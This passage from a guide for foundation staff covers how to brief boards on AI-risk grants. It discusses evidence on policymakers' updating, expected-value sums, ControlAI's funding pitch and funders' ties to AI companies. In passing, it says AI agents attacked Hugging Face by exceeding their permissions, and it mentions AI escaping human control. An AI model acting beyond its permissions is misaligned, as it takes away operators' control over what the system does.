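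More seriously, there is no comparison group. Parliamentarians who accept a meeting about AI risk are probably more interested in it than those who don't, and news about AI was reaching everyone during the same period. ControlAI could have tested its method by choosing at random which parliamentarians to invite first, then comparing the two groups before inviting the rest. The assessment, which recommends giving ControlAI more money, acknowledges this problem. It also acknowledges a conflict of interest, because some ControlAI staff founded the group that wrote it and ControlAI commented on a draft.

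Signatures don't change the law by themselves, but supporters have helped to bring about two debates in the House of Lords. In March 2026, eleven MPs from three parties proposed an amendment that would let a minister order the shutdown of data centres or AI systems in an emergency. The House of Commons had not yet considered it when the assessment appeared. A commenter on *The spectre haunting the AI safety community* doubts that asking for a ban achieves more than quieter work, such as winning support for the UK AI Security Institute and better testing of models. So far, no evidence shows which approach achieves more.

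According to the assessment, British ministers held at least 530 recorded meetings about AI with the industry and its supporters from late 2024 to late 2025, compared with about one with ControlAI. At the technology department, industry voices outnumbered others by 8.7 to 1. Meeting companies is part of a minister's job, and a briefer can expect a minister to already know the case for AI's benefits.

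### How officials respond to evidence

Proper experiments with officials exist in other fields, and the most encouraging one took place at a convention in Brazil. Hjort, Moreira and colleagues (2021), in *How Research Affects Policy*, randomly chose about half of 1,818 mayors and invited them to a 45-minute session on research showing that reminder letters persuade people to pay their taxes. Mayors who came also received a printed summary. Between 15 and 24 months later, the researchers checked which towns were sending such letters.

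Attending the session raised the chance of adoption by 10 percentage points, from a base of 32%. Only 38% of invited mayors attended, so the invitation raised adoption by about four points. The effect was large for one short talk, and it lasted. But the letters were cheap, easy to send and already well tested, and a trusted association of towns hosted the session. Hjort and colleagues accept that a plain recommendation without any research might have worked as well. No measure against an AI catastrophe has a comparable record, so a briefer can't offer a minister the same kind of evidence.

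In a second experiment, Hjort and colleagues showed 764 Brazilian officials the results of studies on early childhood programmes. On average, officials moved their estimates towards the findings, and moved them further when the studies were larger. About a quarter didn't change their estimates.

How far someone *should* move depends on how precise the new evidence is. Vivalt and Coville (2023), in *How Do Policymakers Update Their Beliefs?*, compare officials with this standard rule:

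new estimate = old estimate + *k* × (study result − old estimate)

Here *k* is close to 1 if the study is much more precise than the old estimate, and close to 0 if it is much less precise. Suppose an official expects a programme to raise school attendance by 2 points, and a study finds 6. The new estimate should be 5.2 if the study is precise and *k* is 0.8, but only 2.8 if the study is rough and *k* is 0.2. Someone who ignores precision might revise the estimate to 4 in both cases.

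Vivalt and Coville tested officials, aid workers and researchers (400 people in all, according to World Bank slides). Participants paid too little attention to margins of error and changed their views more in response to good news than bad. Officials also started out more certain than researchers, though they knew less about the programmes. Participants did better when they saw a study's sample size instead of an equivalent margin of error.

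A briefer on AI should be careful with that last result and give the response rate alongside the sample size. "A survey of 2,778 researchers" sounds solid, and with a sample that large, chance had little effect on the average. But the sample size doesn't show what the 85% who didn't reply think, or whether the respondents can predict the future.

Officials also underreact to scale. Toma and Bell (2022), in *Understanding and Increasing Policymakers' Sensitivity to Program Impact*, asked 191 US federal employees from 22 agencies, recruited by the government's Office of Evaluation Sciences, how much they valued programmes with different impacts. The employees' valuations had an elasticity of 0.33, which implies that they would value a programme with twice the impact only about 26% more. The American public was less sensitive still, with an elasticity of 0.21.

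Two simple aids made officials more sensitive to impact. One showed programmes side by side, and the other converted their effects into a yearly cost per person helped. The aids raised the elasticity of officials' valuations by 0.20, to a level at which doubling a programme's impact would add about 44% to its value. The World Bank's *How sensitive are policymakers to impact?* notes that people also felt more certain of their answers with the aids. For a briefing on AI, the side-by-side layout is safer to copy. A board that hears "50 deaths" in one sentence and "800 million deaths" ten minutes later may not register the difference, but a two-row table makes it hard to miss. Calculating a cost per person helped would require a probability that nobody knows, so the result would make a guess look precise.

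Officials also listen to people they regard as their own experts. *Formal Evidence*, an experiment at development-bank workshops, found that officials gave significant weight to advice from local experts and valued studies from their own country. A minister in Wales may be more willing to learn from a computer scientist at Cardiff than from a more famous one in California.

### Conducting the meeting

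The staff member should start by explaining their background. They could say, "I'm not an AI researcher. I've read the documents listed on this page, and I can tell you what they found and where the experts disagree." That way, they claim only the competence they have. If the foundation has already funded groups that work on AI risk, or the staff member belongs to one, they should also tell the board at the start.

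Briefers should have read the original documents, using news reports to find them but not to replace them, because people introduce errors when they repeat claims. The originals make it easy to catch the wrong date for the Nobel Prizes and the false claim that the employees' letter demanded a slowdown.

A trustee may ask a question the staff member can't answer, such as whether a particular safety method would work on a system ten times as capable. "I don't know" is then the correct reply, but it helps to say whether anyone else knows. If the staff member says "I don't know, but it's in the report and I'll send it tomorrow," they should write the question down and answer it by the promised day. If the science is unsettled, they can say "Nobody knows, and these two groups disagree about it," because the board needs to know that before it votes.

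An expert can take the technical questions, in person or by phone. The staff member should choose the expert with some care, because a researcher whose organisation would receive the grant has an interest in the answer. The staff member should tell the board where the expert works and roughly where their views fall in the range of expert opinion. If there is time for a second expert, one who disagrees with the first will be more useful than one who adds detail. If not, the staff member can ask the first expert, in front of the board, for the best argument on the other side.

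*You should start a local org to lobby your representatives* advises non-technical groups to leave a one-page overview and get the staffer's contact details, then to send regular updates. One author had met a legislator's office before the attack on Hugging Face, and so was able to send it good coverage when the news broke. For the foundation's board, the page could contain:

- the decision the board has to make, with its cost;
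- two or three figures, each with its date, the question asked and the number of people who answered;
- the best evidence against the proposal;
- the original documents, by title;
- the staff member's name, role and any interest in the outcome.

The contrary evidence should stay in the briefing, though a nervous speaker will want to cut it to save space. A sentence should follow on how the proposal's supporters answer it, since O'Keefe's review found that raising an objection and answering it persuades people better than not mentioning it. If the supporters have no good answer, the board should see that too.

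## How funders take up the case

A board can accept that a danger is real and still refuse a grant because it doesn't know whether its money would reduce that danger. In 2016, Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, set out the foundation's case for working on AI in *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. He had long thought the risks from AI important and neglected, but had doubted that anyone could do useful work on a technology that might be a century away.

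### What a funder has to decide

Open Philanthropy judged causes by their importance, neglectedness (how little others are doing about them) and tractability (how much difference more work would make). A trustee considering a particular grant also needs to know whether the organisation can carry out the work and how the grant might affect the foundation's reputation.

In 2016 Karnofsky saw few grants that were ready to make. Now the shortage is of people. *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026), from Coefficient Giving (called Open Philanthropy until 2025), describes more promising projects than people to work on them. When people are scarce, some of any new money will go on higher salaries, so the staff member should ask applicants what the grant would let them do that they can't do already.

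Neglectedness has changed even more. In 2016 Karnofsky knew of no other private funder on the scale of Elon Musk, who had by then turned most of his attention to OpenAI. A staff member who tells a board today that hardly anyone funds this work is describing the situation of ten years ago. Coefficient Giving might well fund a strong project anyway, in which case the board's grant would mostly save Coefficient Giving money. It helps to ask applicants who else has considered the project and why they turned it down.

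Trustees don't need to know much about AI to judge whether an organisation delivers. In Open Philanthropy's *Some Key Ways in Which I've Changed My Mind*, Karnofsky recalls his early doubts about the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). Its staff seemed to think they might build AGI themselves, well ahead of anyone else, and he found them unwilling to put their views to measurable tests. He later thought the organisation had improved.

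A foundation's reputation suffers when a group it funds exaggerates. Karnofsky worried that publicity about AI risk had already produced inaccurate news stories, and that more publicity could bring premature regulation and turn AI researchers against the subject. US tax law may also keep a private foundation from funding a campaign it agrees with, because the foundation pays a penalty if it earmarks a grant for lobbying.

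### How the first large funders were persuaded

In January 2015 Musk gave $10 million to the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with dangers from powerful technologies. A few months earlier he had publicly recommended *Superintelligence*, a book by the philosopher Nick Bostrom on how very capable AI could escape human control. Explaining the gift, he said that leading AI researchers thought safety was important and that he agreed with them. Nearly 300 teams applied for grants, and that summer 37 of them received about $7 million in total, part of it from Open Philanthropy.

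A panel of experts chose the winners. Karnofsky writes that his foundation would not have joined if its own non-technical staff had chosen them. A small foundation can also rely on specialists, by paying two or three to review an application or by giving through a fund that already has them.

By the end of 2015 Musk had also helped to found OpenAI. The same worry led him both to pay for safety research and to help start a company that builds AI, so a briefer who convinces a funder of the danger can't be sure what the funder will do next.

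Karnofsky took about eight years to change his mind. When he first heard the argument in 2007, it bothered him that hardly anyone with relevant expertise endorsed it. He assumed that the experts had good counterarguments and weren't bothering to give them. His best guess at the counterargument was that advanced AI would be a tool that answers questions and has no goals of its own.

Then he moved to San Francisco and met people who worked in AI. Their colleagues seemed uninterested in the question or afraid of looking unserious, and he found no sign that they had an unstated rebuttal. He had expected researchers to ignore or attack Bostrom's book, but it was well received, and at least one mainstream AI researcher, Stuart Russell, agreed with Bostrom's central worry. Reports from a Future of Life Institute conference in Puerto Rico settled the matter for him. He concluded that no academic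 field had the relevant expertise, so experts' silence meant little.

That reasoning removes an objection but adds little evidence that the danger is real. Karnofsky looked for critics afterwards. His team asked 35 AI researchers for a conversation, spoke to 25, and met fewer strong sceptics than it expected. But a few prominent researchers who seemed likely to be sceptical declined to talk, which is non-response bias again on a small scale. The tool argument also persisted longer than he expected, since Field's survey found it linked to scepticism among researchers in 2025. Karnofsky listed the risk that he was working in an "echo chamber".

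### Foundations that started from present harms

Other foundations came to AI from different fields. In October 2025 ten American foundations, including Ford, MacArthur, Mellon and Omidyar Network, launched a coalition called Humanity AI. According to the MacArthur Foundation's *Humanity AI commits $500 million to build a people-centered future for AI*, the commitment runs for five years and comes from foundations that support the arts, labour, democracy, education and security.

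Their stated reason concerns who makes decisions about AI. Omidyar Network's *Humanity AI launches $500 million commitment to mobilize civil society* (2025) describes giving people beyond Silicon Valley a stake in the technology. The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Foundations commit $500 million to curb AI developers' influence* (2025) quotes MacArthur's president, John Palfrey, as arguing that "the stakes are too high to defer decisions to a handful of companies". People can accept that argument without estimating the probability of extinction. A staff member whose trustees think like Palfrey could start with concentration of power, which people already complain about and which is also one of the routes to a much larger disaster.

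But announcements like these are written for the public and don't record what anyone said in the boardrooms beforehand. Karnofsky's long account of his own doubts is unusual.

### How much money there is

Humanity AI's $500 million comes to $100 million a year, and its first grants, in May 2026, totaled just over $18 million, according to Granted AI's *Ten Foundations, $500 Million, One Pooled Fund* (2026). Coefficient Giving committed $168 million to AI safety in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, and expects to pass $1 billion in 2026. In August alone it committed $352 million.

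The forum post *AI safety funder bulletin* (2026) estimates what the main funders of AI safety will give this year.

| Funder | Expected in 2026 |
|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $1 billion |
| Longview Philanthropy | $350 million |
| OpenAI Foundation | $250 million |
| Macroscopic | $100 million |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $30 million |

Adding four smaller funders brings the total to about $1.8 billion, over half of it from Coefficient Giving. Many of the figures are guesses (Longview's is double its total for the first six months), and some money is counted twice because funders give to each other.

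Coefficient Giving argues for hurrying because many experts now expect very powerful AI sooner than they did, and because a large increase in donations may be coming, which organisations can use well only if they start growing now. A foundation with $50,000 to give might find more opportunities in small grants to new groups. EA Funds (2026), launching a fund of its own, points out that large grants to established groups depend on the earlier small grants that got those groups started.

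### What experiments on donors show

For *The Effect of Effectiveness* (2017), Dean Karlan and Daniel Wood worked with Freedom from Hunger, an American charity, on its fundraising letters. Every letter told the story of one person the charity had helped, and some added scientific evidence that the charity's programmes work. Overall the evidence made no difference, but among people who had donated recently, it made large past donors more likely to give and small ones less likely.

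Karlan and Wood suspect that larger donors care more about results, while smaller donors give partly for the good feeling, which a paragraph about research can spoil. If so, professional grant-makers would resemble the larger donors. But a "large" gift in this study was about $100, and the difference between larger and smaller donors appeared only within a subgroup. The charity could also cite real trials, whereas no trial has shown that a grant reduced the risk of an AI catastrophe.

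Fundraisers often describe a single victim instead of citing statistics. In *Sympathy and Callousness* (2007), Small, Loewenstein and Slovic paid people $5 to fill in a survey, then invited them to donate some of it. Those who read about a hungry seven-year-old girl gave $2.38 on average, those who read statistics about hunger gave $1.14, and those who read both gave $1.43. Maier, Wong and Feldman repeated the experiment with about 1,000 people in *Revisiting and Rethinking the Identifiable Victim Effect* (2023) and found no such effect. A briefer loses little by leaving out a victim's story, and the worst AI risks have no victims yet.

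Insensitivity to scale is a more serious problem for this subject. In the early 1990s, Desvousges and colleagues asked people what they would pay to save birds from drowning in oil ponds. The average answers were $80 for 2,000 birds, $78 for 20,000 and $88 for 200,000.

In *Insensitivity to the Value of Human Life* (1997), Fetherstonhaugh and colleagues asked participants to imagine running a foundation with $10 million for medical research, and to name the fewest lives a treatment must save to deserve the money. When a disease threatened 15,000 people, the median answer was 9,000. When it threatened 290,000, the median rose to 100,000. The participants seem to have wanted a substantial share of the problem solved, so they would have rejected a treatment that saved 50,000 people from the larger disease. A grant that slightly reduces an enormous risk will look weak to anyone who thinks this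 way. The participants were not professionals, but the federal employees in Toma and Bell's study showed a milder form of the same tendency.

Direct studies of grant-makers are scarce, and the best ones concern science. *Is Blinded Review Enough?* (Kolev, Fuentes-Medel and Murray, 2019) examined research proposals to the Gates Foundation, whose reviewers did not know who had written them. Proposals that used broad words scored higher than those that used narrow technical ones, but did not lead to better research. *Looking Across and Looking Beyond the Knowledge Frontier* (Boudreau and colleagues, 2016) found that medical researchers gave highly novel proposals lower scores. Both results could help applicants, but they also give boards reason to check how their reviewers judge proposals. No published experiment seems to have tested rival cases for AI risk on foundation staff.

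Coefficient Giving describes a quicker and more personal process. A typical grant now needs the approval of one person besides the investigator. Twelve days after first speaking with Jacob Tsimerman, a winner of the Fields Medal in mathematics, the funder agreed to give $10 million to help him set up an institute. Few boards would or should make decisions this quickly with so few people.

### An expected-value sum

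People who argue for AI grants often multiply a small probability by a very large number of lives. For example, they might assume that a $1 million grant would cut a 1% risk of human extinction by one part in a million, and that extinction would kill 8 billion people.

0.01 × 0.000001 × 8,000,000,000 = 80 lives

That is $12,500 per life saved. The charity evaluator GiveWell has estimated that its top charities save a life for very roughly $5,000, so on these assumptions malaria nets save more lives per dollar. Each row below changes one assumption.

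| Change | Expected lives saved | Cost per life |
|---|---|---|
| None | 80 | $12,500 |
| The risk is 10% | 800 | $1,250 |
| The risk is 0.01% | 0.8 | $1.25 million |
| The cut is one part in 100 million | 0.8 | $1.25 million |
| A trillion future people also count | about 10,000 | about $100 |
| A 40% chance that the grant backfires by the same amount | 16 | $62,500 |

The answer also depends on what "one part in a million" means. If it means subtracting one millionth from the probability, rather than a millionth of the 1%, the answer is 8,000 lives.

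Experts have argued about the 1%, but nobody has measured the one part in a million, and it is hard to see how anyone could. Whether to count the trillion future people is a moral choice, the one Parfit's argument addresses. A staff member can therefore get almost any answer from this calculation, and a trustee who has seen a few like it will know that.

A subtler reason for distrust is that a board that funds the project with the highest estimate is mostly rewarding the largest error. Suppose twenty applicants have projects that would each save 100 lives, and each independently guesses its own figure, which may be up to ten times too high or too low. If the errors are spread evenly on a logarithmic scale, there is a 96% chance that the highest estimate will be over 500 lives.

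Karnofsky encountered an extreme version of the expected-value argument among MIRI's supporters. Most seemed to argue that MIRI's goal was so important that even an infinitesimal chance of success made MIRI the best charity. Karnofsky rejected this argument, as did MIRI. Philosophers call the problem Pascal's mugging, a term that came from MIRI, because anyone could use the same reasoning to take your money by promising a large enough reward. Karnofsky's 2016 case also used expected value, but with ordinary probabilities, starting from at least a 10% chance of transformative AI within 20 years.

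Defenders of these calculations can reasonably reply that the mugger's story is almost certainly false, whereas a 1% chance of catastrophe is not small, even if one grant would reduce it only slightly. One donation to cancer research also makes only a small difference to a large problem. A board that refuses to calculate is still making a judgement, since turning the grant down means deciding that it's worth less than something else.

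The calculation helps trustees find which assumption they disagree about, but it shouldn't settle the vote. Coefficient Giving doesn't seem to let one such calculation decide everything. *$3.5 Billion in Additional Commitments to GiveWell’s Recommendations for 2027–2028* (Reid, 2026) puts the funder's commitments to GiveWell's recommendations at $4.5 billion over three years, including $1 billion in 2026, about as much as it is giving to AI safety.

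### A case that doesn't need extinction

The staff member could instead ask for something the board can see. Suppose a university team wants $300,000 to test the AI agents hospitals are starting to buy, particularly whether the agents stay within their permissions.

| By month | What the board receives |
|---|---|
| 3 | A published test plan, and two hospitals willing to take part |
| 6 | Results for three products, failures included |
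| 12 | A free test kit, with at least five other hospitals using it |

The board pays half at the start and the rest only if the month-six results arrive. The grant pays for itself if the tests stop one hospital from buying a system that would cost $300,000 to replace, so a trustee who thinks extinction is a fantasy can vote for it. Researchers would learn something about loss of control from the same tests, since OpenAI's agents reached Hugging Face by going beyond their permissions.

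Karnofsky also preferred work that would be useful in many different futures, and Coefficient Giving funds some work of this kind. For example, Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, which it funds, helped to investigate the Hugging Face attack independently. Anyone who uses AI agents can learn from the investigation, whatever they think about superintelligence.

This approach can favor projects that look good to everybody but aren't the best for either purpose. It can also overlook work on controlling much more capable systems, some of which has no product to show within a year. Testing hospital software could be excellent value and do almost nothing to prevent extinction. If preventing extinction is the real reason for the request, the board should be told that as well as the ordinary benefits.

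### ControlAI's $50 million pitch

ControlAI published a much bolder request in 2026. Miotti, Amadori and Alfour, in *Preventing extinction from ASI on a $50M yearly budget*, ask donors to pay for a campaign to ban artificial superintelligence (ASI) worldwide. They put the chance of success at about 10% with $50 million a year and about 30% with $500 million.

The $50 million would pay for about 18 people to brief the US Congress, about six to approach state legislators, and teams the size of the British one in the other G7 countries. About $16 million would go to advertising. At typical YouTube prices, that would buy between 700 million and 5.3 billion views. The lower figure is enough for every American adult to see an advertisement about three times. They think people need to see a message at least seven to ten times to remember it, so they would probably target a tenth of adults or fewer.

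The strengths of ControlAI's plan are its detail and its targets, such as the number of lawmakers who publicly mention extinction after a briefing. The plan offers much less to a trustee who thinks extinction is very unlikely, because ControlAI works only on that risk and would consider it a failure if its staff spent time on job losses.

The 10% is the weak point. A footnote explains that the probabilities come "mostly by gut feeling" and lists six barriers, from keeping a good internal culture while growing fast to getting the United States and China to join or deterring those who don't. If each barrier had a 68% chance of being overcome once the earlier ones had been, the overall chance would be about 10% (0.68⁶). At 50% each, it would be under 2%, and few people could say whether their gut feeling about diplomacy with China is closer to 50% or 68%.

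Readers of the forum version, *$50 million a year for a 10% chance to ban ASI*, challenged the estimate in its title. One asked for a forecasting record, such as past annual reports that had accurately predicted costs and results. Another downvoted the post because the title was based on a footnote. ControlAI replied that two of the authors had independently reached similar guesses, and it changed the title, after which the critic changed their vote. Agreement between two colleagues working from the same plan is weak evidence for the estimate, but the quick correction probably helped the organisation.

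Other questions would suit any board:

- *Is the 10% for one year or several?* The pitch speaks of "the next few years", so the real price may be several times $50 million.
- *Could it backfire?* One reader argued that earlier warnings about AI had led to the founding of OpenAI and Anthropic, and that warning governments could start an arms race. ControlAI answered that democratic governments spread decisions among many people, which favours caution. When someone else pointed out that politics had limited nuclear weapons, the reply was that politics had also created them.
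- *Why not spend nearly all of it in the United States?* ControlAI wants several countries to champion a ban, partly because it can't tell in advance which will respond.
- *Will AI companies lobby harder in response?* ControlAI expects them to do that anyway.
- *What happens if you win?* Closing down would be fine, one answer ran, though somebody would have to keep the ban enforced.

How much is worth spending on a danger depends on how much of the danger the spending would remove. One supportive reader multiplied a 1% to 5% risk by the world's yearly output of $111 trillion, got an expected loss of at least $1.1 trillion, and concluded that the world should spend that much. That figure estimates the size of the danger, but spending a trillion dollars would be a waste if it did nothing to reduce the danger.

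The authors' own figures also imply that each percentage point costs more as the budget grows. The first $50 million buys ten points, at $5 million each, and the next $450 million buys twenty, at $22.5 million each. ControlAI asks for gifts of at least $100,000. In the United States, it is the kind of non-profit that may lobby freely and gifts to it are not tax-deductible, so a board's lawyer should see the request before the board does.

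### Ties to a movement and to AI companies

Much of the money and many of the people in this field come from effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good. Karnofsky now counts himself a member, but he used to distrust part of the movement. In *Three Key Issues I've Changed My Mind About* (2016), he recalls people who reached very unusual conclusions by simple logic without investigating deeply. Trustees may share that distrust, or they may remember FTX, the cryptocurrency exchange whose founder was among the movement's best-known donors. FTX collapsed in 2022 amid fraud, and its bankruptcy estate later sought money back from charities.

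The overlap also affects the evidence, since Open Philanthropy helped pay for the AI Impacts survey, LEAP and the adversarial collaboration. If it also funds the applicant, a trustee could fairly ask whether anyone outside the movement agrees. A review by someone with no connection to the movement would help more than another endorsement from within it.

Funders' ties to AI companies are growing. *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* (Stan, 2026) reports that in September 2026 Alexander Berger, Coefficient Giving's chief executive, predicted that AI wealth would add about $40 billion a year to American philanthropy if Anthropic and OpenAI went public. Anthropic has since gone public, and its seven co-founders say they will give away 80% of their equity, according to KQED's *Anthropic’s Record IPO Raises Hopes for a Charitable Windfall*. The OpenAI Foundation owns a large stake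 in OpenAI. Karnofsky has joined Anthropic, according to 80,000 Hours' *Holden Karnofsky on dozens of amazing opportunities to make AI safer*.

Some of the groups that check AI companies may soon depend on money that shrinks if those companies do badly. They might go easy on a company whose shares fund their salaries, or run out of money in a crash. Chen (2026), in *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, asked colleagues how likely leading AI companies are to lose, say, 80% of their value within two years. One reported an estimate of 10% from Claude, Anthropic's own model, but would have guessed higher. Another thought safety funding might matter less after such a fall, since AI would presumably be advancing more slowly.

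A foundation with no stake in AI can therefore offer grantees a degree of independence that Coefficient Giving can't, even with its billion. A group that tests Anthropic's models can criticise them more freely if part of its budget comes from elsewhere, and a modest grant may be enough. The staff member should find out what share of an applicant's income comes from AI companies, their employees or their shareholders, and include the figure in the one-page summary.

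Turning the request down wouldn't keep a board clear of AI money. The Against Malaria Foundation's *Coefficient Giving commits future equity from its AI and biosecurity investments* (2026) announces that some of the proceeds of AI will now pay for mosquito nets.
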